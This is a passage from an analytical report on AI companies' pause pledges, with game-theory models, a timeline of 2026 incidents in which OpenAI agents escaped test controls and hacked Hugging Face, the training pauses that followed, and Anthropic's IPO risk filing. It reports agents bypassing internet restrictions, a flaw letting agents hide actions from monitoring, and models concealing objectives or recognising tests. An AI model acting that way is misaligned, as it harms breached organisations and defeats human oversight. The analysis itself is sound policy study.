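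Some critics still objected to the new policy in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included it among nine complaints about Anthropic, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its refusal to give in to the Pentagon. A company with a good record on other issues can evidently withstand this kind of criticism.

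### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why even a fairly large reputational penalty may fail to make a company keep its pledge. Two companies, A and B, have promised to pause if their safeguards are not ready, and each must decide whether to keep the promise. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the pledge | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 − R |
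| **A drops it** | 4 − R, −10 | −2, −2 |

If only one company keeps the pledge, it loses 10 because its rival takes its customers and its lead. The rival gains 4 from moving ahead, minus a reputational penalty R. If both drop the pledge, neither gains a lead and both face more danger, so each loses 2.

Suppose R is 2. If B keeps the pledge, A gets 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops the pledge, A loses 2 by dropping it too and 10 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the pledge whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the pledge and lose 2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it.

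Now suppose R is 6. If B keeps the pledge, A would get −2 by dropping it, so A keeps it too. Both companies keeping the pledge is now stable, because neither gains by dropping it first. But if B drops it, A still loses 10 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it, so A drops it too. Both companies dropping the pledge is therefore also stable. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each company will keep the pledge if it's sure enough that the other will.

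How sure it has to be depends on R. If p is the probability that B keeps the pledge, A does better by keeping it when

p > 8 / (R + 4)

If the penalty R for breaking a promise to pause is 6, company A will keep its promise only if it thinks company B is at least 80% likely to keep its own. If R is 12, 50% is enough. A larger penalty therefore lowers the confidence each company needs in the other, but a company that is certain its rival has withdrawn will still withdraw.

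This happens because the game applies the penalty only to a company that drops the pledge alone. Blame works roughly this way in practice, since the first company to break a promise makes news, while the fourth is part of a trend and can point to the other three. If critics blamed the second company as heavily as the first, each would lose 2 + R when they dropped the pledge together, and R would need to be above 8 for A to keep the pledge alone. If critics split the blame equally between the two, R would need to be above 16.

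The order of events fits an assurance problem. In February and April 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on what competitors did, about a year before Anthropic withdrew its pledge. Anthropic could hardly have been 80% sure that its rivals would pause. But the order would be the same if R had always been small, so it does not show which game the companies were playing. The mild reaction to Anthropic is poor evidence about R because Anthropic was not the first to withdraw. The reaction to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which was also mild, is better evidence.

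The result also depends on the loss of 10 for a company that keeps the pledge when its rival doesn't, which may be too high for a short pause. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and May. If the loss were only 1, a company whose rival had dropped the pledge would lose less by keeping it than by dropping it too. With R above 4, it would keep the pledge whatever the rival did.

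Anthropic's original pledge had no time limit. If the safeguards had proved impossible to build, the pause could have lasted for years. A promise to pause for at most three months would protect the public less, but a company might keep it despite pressure from competitors.

### Published models of AI races

Many models of AI races leave out customers and the press. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. A team does better if it is more skilled or skips more safety work, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. The danger generally grows with the number of teams and with how much each one dislikes the idea of a rival winning. It also grows when the teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety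 to give up to catch up. Anthropic's new commitments require it to watch its competitors closely, and in this model such knowledge can increase the danger.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models media coverage as an informal sanction. It simulates populations of self-interested developers and users, in which successful strategies spread. Developers save money by making unsafe products but may lose their reputation if the media report it, and users can pay to follow the coverage before deciding what to adopt. In this model, media coverage can sustain safe development without a regulator, but not if the coverage is unreliable, or if following it or making products safe costs too much.

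*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds regulators, who may do their job badly. If users trust AI products only when regulators have been effective, regulators do their job properly and make developers behave well, as long as regulation does not cost too much.

Both models with users give more hopeful results than the game above, but the assumptions behind those results limit how far they apply to pause pledges. Unsafe products harm the users themselves, so users have a reason to find out which products are safe, whereas a pause mostly protects other people. In the media model, a careless developer also saves only the cost of safety work and gains no lead over a rival. The results therefore seem more relevant to ordinary product faults, such as the errors in face-analysis software that IBM and Microsoft fixed within months, than to the decision to hold back a finished model.

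Amodei believes informal pressure between developers is stronger than such arguments suggest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this. In the game, this would raise R for a company that lacks the practice. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own.

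That claim comes from someone with an interest in the conclusion, but it is plausible because these companies compete hard for researchers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. The pause pledges are also a counterexample, because rivals copied the framework, which was easy to publish, and then weakened the part that could have stopped them from training a model.

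### Conditional promises and legislation

In an assurance problem, it is reasonable to promise to keep a pledge if everyone else does, and Anthropic's commitment to match rivals with strong safeguards works this way. But Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If there were five such rivals, and an independent 80% chance of satisfactory evidence for each, the chance of having it for all five would be about 33%. Several developers have not published a safety framework. A promise with this condition may never take effect, even if the company makes it sincerely.

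A law can avoid this problem, because a regulator can fine the fourth offender as heavily as the first. In the game, a fine of more than 8 would make keeping the pledge the better choice even after the rival had dropped it. By late 2026 Anthropic was asking for something similar. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed that Congress require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. The gap gives a rough idea of race pressure, since the company is willing to wait about a fifth as long alone as it would accept if every developer had to wait. Some of the gap may also reflect that Anthropic called its own rule an experiment.

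Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This too is a pledge to pause, and it does not depend on competitors. But unlike the 2023 version, which gave outsiders a level to check, it has no threshold or test. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

Under its transparency law, California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish one document for legal purposes and another for their wider voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) describes the voluntary one as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". This separation is understandable, but it probably means that only critics, staff and customers can enforce the most demanding promises.

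Both voluntary policies may soon change again. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, and that it had not always noticed such acceleration immediately. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another update to its policy, this time to preserve human control over the development of its models. The update might be stricter than the current version. But Anthropic's promises to delay seem to take effect at this threshold, so the company could again revise them before they have ever applied.

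## The breaches by AI agents in mid-2026 and the pauses that followed

Less than five months after Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each suspended part of their training, although neither was still willing to promise a pause in advance. No regulator had ordered the suspensions, but several kinds of pressure arrived at nearly the same time.

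### What happened and who made it public

The victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was the first to disclose the breach. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agents, as eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted.

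Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

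OpenAI learned late that it was responsible for the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had investigated a problem internally and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, but found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Since OpenAI was already investigating, it might have discovered the breach without Hugging Face's announcement, but it is impossible to say whether it would have published the news as quickly.

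CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). So OpenAI, the company best placed to understand the evidence, had it for weeks while training continued.

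Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Its announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which suggests that one company's embarrassment prompted another to check its own records. By then, disclosure may also have seemed safer than waiting for a victim to come forward.

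In these breaches, the chance of exposure, d, depended on the victim. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion within days and had a reason to warn its users. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may never have noticed the activity themselves.

### From July to December

| Date in 2026 | Companies and staff | Governments |
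|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announces the breach; OpenAI identifies its agents | – |
| 28–30 July | AI company staff publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Anthropic discloses its breaches | – |
| 7–18 August | OpenAI restricts work on its next model, Astra, then announces a pause in some training | – |
| 26–31 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports; OpenAI restarts its largest training run; Anthropic announces its own pause | – |
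| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 8–14 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board; Amodei calls for slower progress | Senator Hawley opens a probe of OpenAI; President Trump rejects a slowdown |
| 20–25 September | Another OpenAI agent reaches the internet; OpenAI pauses more of its work and announces it | – |
| 28–30 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Six companies sign a White House accord; the Federal Trade Commission confirms a probe |
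| October | OpenAI resumes training; METR staff begin work inside Anthropic | – |
| November | Anthropic lists its shares; Amodei proposes legislation | – |

OpenAI first paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that this training had stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

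On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The shelved release was probably the largest sacrifice. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's rivals went ahead with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause and ten days after its chief executive had called for slower progress, and Google announced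 Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

### The companies' own alarm

OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). A company that pauses would probably cite safety whatever its motive, so the statement alone is weak evidence of why OpenAI paused.

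The September pause is better evidence because it began around the day of the new escape, and the public learned of that escape only when OpenAI reported it about five days later. Customers, journalists and senators could not have pressed the company about it before then. OpenAI may still have expected the news to get out, as it had in July, and pressure over the earlier breaches was already high. The Associated Press also tied the pause to other incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

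Alarm need not mean concern for people outside the company, though. A developer whose agents can leave their test environment risks its own code, data and unreleased models, and the July attack had already compromised OpenAI's research systems. Even a company that cared only about itself would have had good reason to stop and fix its security. OpenAI announced tighter security for its research environments, closer monitoring of the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and more research on alignment (making a model's aims match what people intended). The tighter security mostly protects OpenAI. More alignment research would be harder to explain by self-protection, but it is also the hardest of these measures for outsiders to check.

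OpenAI's agents had been escaping for weeks before July without causing a comparable pause. These missed warnings suggest that alarm at the models' behaviour was not enough by itself to make the company stop training. It seems to have become alarmed enough to do so only when the behaviour reached somebody else's systems.

### Staff who signed and one who resigned

On 28 July, staff of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and eventually over 1,290. In a copy of the launch-day list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted, 867 signatories gave their names and 267 (24%) stayed anonymous. By comparison, six of the thirteen people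 behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous.

One likely reason for the greater openness is that some company leaders signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). Both companies also endorsed the text (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

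The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not threaten to quit, whereas OpenAI's staff in November 2023 made a specific demand of their own board and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. An employer could satisfy the 2026 signatories by agreeing with them, and the two leading employers did so almost immediately.

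The statement may still have made pausing less risky for developers. A developer that stops training has to worry that its best researchers will leave for a company that carries on. Managers had less reason to fear this once over a thousand people at several companies had said publicly that they wanted the option of slowing down. OpenAI announced its first pause three weeks after the statement, which is consistent with such an effect but does not show that there was one.

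Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested, so the warning cost him money. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits him with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

Coxon probably had little influence on the other events of the next few days. On 9 September OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment to its foundation's board (Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors*, 2026), but it is unlikely to have chosen and recruited a director overnight, and its agreement with California's attorney general already obliged it to appoint one by late October. Amodei could have written his essay of 12 September in four days, but its pledge to give outsiders the same access as an employee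 had probably taken longer to prepare. Anthropic's training pause and OpenAI's first one both came before Coxon left.

Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

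### Fear of regulators

The timeline lists no government action until September. Senator Hawley opened his probe about three weeks after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Axios reported that this probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it can't have been a response to the breach, though it may have made the companies more careful over the summer. There was also an inquiry in Australia.

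The White House accord of 29 September came after both of OpenAI's pauses had begun. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls and independent evaluations, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, telling reporters, in Alberto's account, that "whoever wins AI wins". Developers in the United States had little reason that summer to expect a federal order to stop.

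Companies can act on existing laws before a regulator does. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework are no great threat. The maximum for one violation is $1m, which OpenAI would take in within about 13 minutes at annual revenue of $40bn. Lawsuits from hacked organisations could cost far more. Breaking into someone's computers is illegal in most countries. It is unsettled who is liable when an AI agent does so by itself, but any company's lawyers would want to avoid a second case that might decide the question.

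On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. It may not have feared regulation, but it may equally have expected regulation and wanted to help write it, or wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

### Reputation and the customers who stayed

If reputation was behind the pauses, it worked through the fear of losing customers rather than actual losses. OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40bn by mid-August, according to press reports, and near $70bn by 29 September, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about the second figure, which remains unconfirmed. A 75% rise in under seven weeks is suspiciously fast, and the two figures may measure different things. But even if the true September figure was $55bn, revenue had grown by more than a third while the breaches were in the news.

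Bloomberg reported, also on 29 September, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors at a valuation of about $1.4tn, up from $852bn in March. That report too was unconfirmed, and investors may not agree to that valuation. Still, a company in serious trouble with its funders would be unlikely to seek a valuation 64% higher than half a year earlier.

Businesses had more reason to worry about the breaches than users had to worry about Grok's images, since an agent that ignores its limits in a test might also ignore them in a customer's systems. Perhaps businesses trusted OpenAI to fix the problem, or saw no safer supplier because Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed breaches. An attack by several hundred cooperating agents also showed how capable OpenAI's models had become.

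Concern for reputation explains why developers publicized the pauses better than it explains why they paused. A developer that only wanted to repair its systems could have done so quietly, but OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference on 5 August, published a 37-page report, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, for their own review, which ran to 91 pages (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). It was slower to publicize the restart, which it announced on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed.

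Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look careful, because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Alberto mentions, as one of several readings of Amodei's essay, that it was a marketing ploy ahead of that listing. A warning that the industry may soon lose control of its products seems unlikely to attract investors, but Anthropic has always presented itself as the careful developer, so the essay could serve as both a warning and marketing.

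### Why no single pressure explains a pause

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a developer will pause if it expects to lose more than $300m by carrying on. It expects to lose $200m from the danger to its own systems, $100m from lost reputation, $100m from lawsuits and regulators, and $50m from departing staff. The total is $450m, so it pauses. Without the reputational loss, the total would be $350m and the company would still pause. The same is true without only the legal risk or only the staff risk. If we test the pressures by removing one at a time, none of the outside pressures caused the pause. But without all three, the total would be $200m and the company would carry on.

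Asking whether the company would have paused without a given outside pressure therefore makes each one seem to have had no effect, even where they decided the matter together. The danger to the company's own systems is different in this example, because without it the other three total only $250m.

The American developers all faced the same president and much the same press, but they responded differently. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, then said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI, whose agents were the most involved in the breaches, paused the most work. With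 so few companies, this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits best with the view that a developer's own breach influenced its response more than the general political and press climate did.

The September pause was probably OpenAI's own decision, and self-protection would have been reason enough for it. The August pause was more of a mixture of OpenAI's own choice and pressure, because the company announced it four weeks after identifying its agents, and staff and reporters had been active in the meantime. The pledges on outside evaluators came more from rivalry, since each company had something to lose by seeming less open than the other.

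### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in September that each frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared the team to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other developers. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said the need to pace frontier development had been a primary topic there in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

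The case for such access rests on an admission by Amodei in the same essay. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI also set the limits of the independent review of the July breach, asking METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Its agents' behaviour had emerged in May, so the review missed most of the period in which OpenAI overlooked the warnings.

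In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, though METR may publicly disagree with them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs permission to publish.

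These terms are better than those of the paid testers whose conflicts of interest worried the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They also seem to have taken some bargaining, since, according to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies still choose their evaluators.

The small number of reviewers is another limit. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. In December, Mowshowitz judged that neither company had delivered the full employee-like access it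 had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found with only partial access in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the weaknesses were reported.

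### Why a breach moved companies when forecasts had not

Researchers had warned for years about agents escaping control. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause but repeated its objection to pausing alone (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that no treaty obliged rival companies and governments to accept the same limits. On 30 July the industry still agreed that no developer could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of August, two developers had done so, though only for a few weeks.

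A pause could achieve more after July 2026 because there was an obvious list of work to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September 2026 to send teams of its own agents to look for ways out. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which it then fixed. A pause for specific repairs can end when they are done, which makes it much cheaper than one that lasts until somebody solves alignment.

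A forecast also leaves room for doubt about whether anything is wrong. Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and stresses that these numbers are his own beliefs, not the output of a model. A manager who thinks the right figure is 0.1% has no quick way to settle the disagreement. By contrast, nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face was another technology company, with the skill to prove the attack and an audience of AI developers who used its services. That made r, the chance of being noticed and believed, far higher than it could be for any forecast.

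The breach may also have eased the assurance problem behind the pause pledges by making each company surer of what its rivals would do. Every developer learned of the breach at the same time, and each could guess that the others were also checking their systems. Their chief executives then said publicly that they were doing so. But the pauses that followed were short and the companies chose the dates separately, so they are a weak test of whether the companies would pause for months.

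### What a warning after a breach is worth

The July breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Christiano's two figures also imply a rising danger. A risk of 4% in the first year and 15% over three years works out to an average of about 6% in each of the second and third years.

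A warning reduces risk only if it comes before the catastrophe and people use it well. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if companies never learned from breaches. Suppose 80% of the routes to it would first produce a smaller, visible breach, and companies would respond well enough to close the route half the time. Warnings would then prevent 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the risk, lowering the chance of a catastrophe to 6%. Even if companies responded perfectly to every warning, a 2% chance would remain from the routes that give none.

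The record so far suggests that a response rate of one half is not pessimistic. The second escape by an OpenAI agent came 33 days after the company announced its new safeguards and 17 days after it began releasing Astra. It was much smaller than the first, and OpenAI stopped the run, so the safeguards may have helped, but they were plainly not enough to prevent another escape.

The share of routes that give a visible warning could also fall as models improve. The July agents left traces that Hugging Face could follow, but a more capable system might exploit a flaw like the one METR and Redwood found and hide what it did. OpenAI's own tests were somewhat reassuring, since its agents did not find a way to the internet that they could trivially exploit while concealing their activity. That result does not rule out ways that are harder to exploit.

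Companies learn from a breach mainly about the kind of failure that has just happened. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their test environments and monitoring, which addresses agents that escape. These changes don't help when a model gives a stranger good advice on making a biological weapon, and the first visible sign of that failure could be an outbreak.

People also tend to punish near misses too lightly. If each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500bn of damage and otherwise causes almost none, the expected harm is $500m per escape. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, customers, investors and courts see and react to a minor incident, so the developer pays a small fraction of $500m. In the remaining case it would owe more than almost any company could pay. A penalty for the escape itself, regardless of the damage, would come closer to the expected harm, but customers and investors have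 shown no sign of imposing one.

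## Anthropic's stock market listing and how investors price catastrophic risk

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company whose main business is training frontier models to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. On 26 October it had published the required prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to prospective shareholders, and it amended the document on 2 November. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that its products might cause a catastrophe, and investors then bought the shares at a higher price than it had first asked. The sale is therefore some evidence on whether investors pay less for a developer's shares because of catastrophic tail risk, although a share price is a poor measure of this.

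### What Anthropic told investors

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, whereas SpaceX had used 38 pages of a shorter filing. Many of the risks are ordinary, such as competition and the supply of computing power. But Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

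*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights some of the filing's less familiar warnings. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic's models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and the company warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic added that models may recognise when it is testing them, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

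Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than it could build safeguards, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Shared blame gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also weakens each company's own incentive to be careful. If five developers share the backlash from an incident equally, the one that caused it bears only a fifth of the damage.

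The company also depends on a few large buyers. Its five biggest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Revenue for that period was $33.2bn, so the five paid an average of about $1.7bn each. A buyer of that size can expect answers to hard questions about safety, which an individual subscriber can't. However, Boston 25 News names SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers Anthropic relies on. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, and Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, so neither is an obvious advocate for the safety of third parties.

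Anthropic also listed the loss of key staff as a risk, and it told investors that its views on safety might cost them money. It said its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company mentioned investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, but it expects to continue its advocacy.

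Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so losing them would have little direct effect. The larger danger is that official hostility will deter commercial customers. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead them to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, even if the company wins in court.

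The length of these warnings is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes them. Companies list risks partly because shareholders may sue over concealed ones, and a long list protects a company whether or not it thinks the risks are likely. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic did not say in the September draft how much it spends on safety, though it has said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. Investors can't work out from these disclosures how likely a catastrophe is, or whether Anthropic is spending enough to prevent one.

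In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing presents all the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He would like the company to publish a second document on how AI harms everyone else, such as people whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly accuses. The criticism is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, and Anthropic covered more than most companies do. Its filing mentions disinformation and the concentration of power, which were almost always missing from the filings Allmendinger and colleagues studied, though its warnings are mostly general.

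### The first day of trading

Anthropic first planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell about 980 million at $83. This raised $81.3bn, the most any company had ever raised in a listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The price valued Anthropic at about $1.1tn, or $1.5tn including stock options and similar claims on future shares.

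The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), so a rising market doesn't explain the gain over the offer price.

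Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the preceding weeks, but apparently for reasons other than the warning about existential risk. Reuters had reported the warning on 28 September, and in early October prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2tn. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they lowered their estimates after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4% on 5 November. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that news of slower revenue growth had cut the company's expected value by about 4%.

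This doesn't prove that investors ignored the danger. Prices respond to new information, and investors could have taken the danger into account long before the prospectus appeared, since Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%.

### What a share price can reveal about catastrophe

How much the risk of a catastrophe should lower Anthropic's share price depends on who would survive it. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would every other investment. Mowshowitz points out that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. An investor who thinks extinction is quite likely therefore has no financial reason to avoid Anthropic's shares in particular, and a small investor who refuses to buy them hardly changes the chance of extinction.

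A catastrophe that ruined Anthropic and left most of the economy standing should lower the price a lot. A standard formula for the value of a company with steadily growing payouts is

value = next year's payout / (required return − growth)

Suppose a company will pay its owners $45bn next year, its payouts grow by 5% a year, and investors require a return of 8%. The company is worth $45bn / (8% − 5%), or $1.5tn. If investors see a 1% chance each year that a catastrophe wipes out the company, the effect is much like raising the required return by one percentage point, so the value falls to about $45bn / (9% − 5%), or $1.1tn.

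However, investors who saw no danger but expected growth of 4% instead of 5% would arrive at the same price. Analysts disagreed about much more than that, with early views ranging from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research, according to The Tech Portal. The price could therefore include a large discount for catastrophe that no one could detect.

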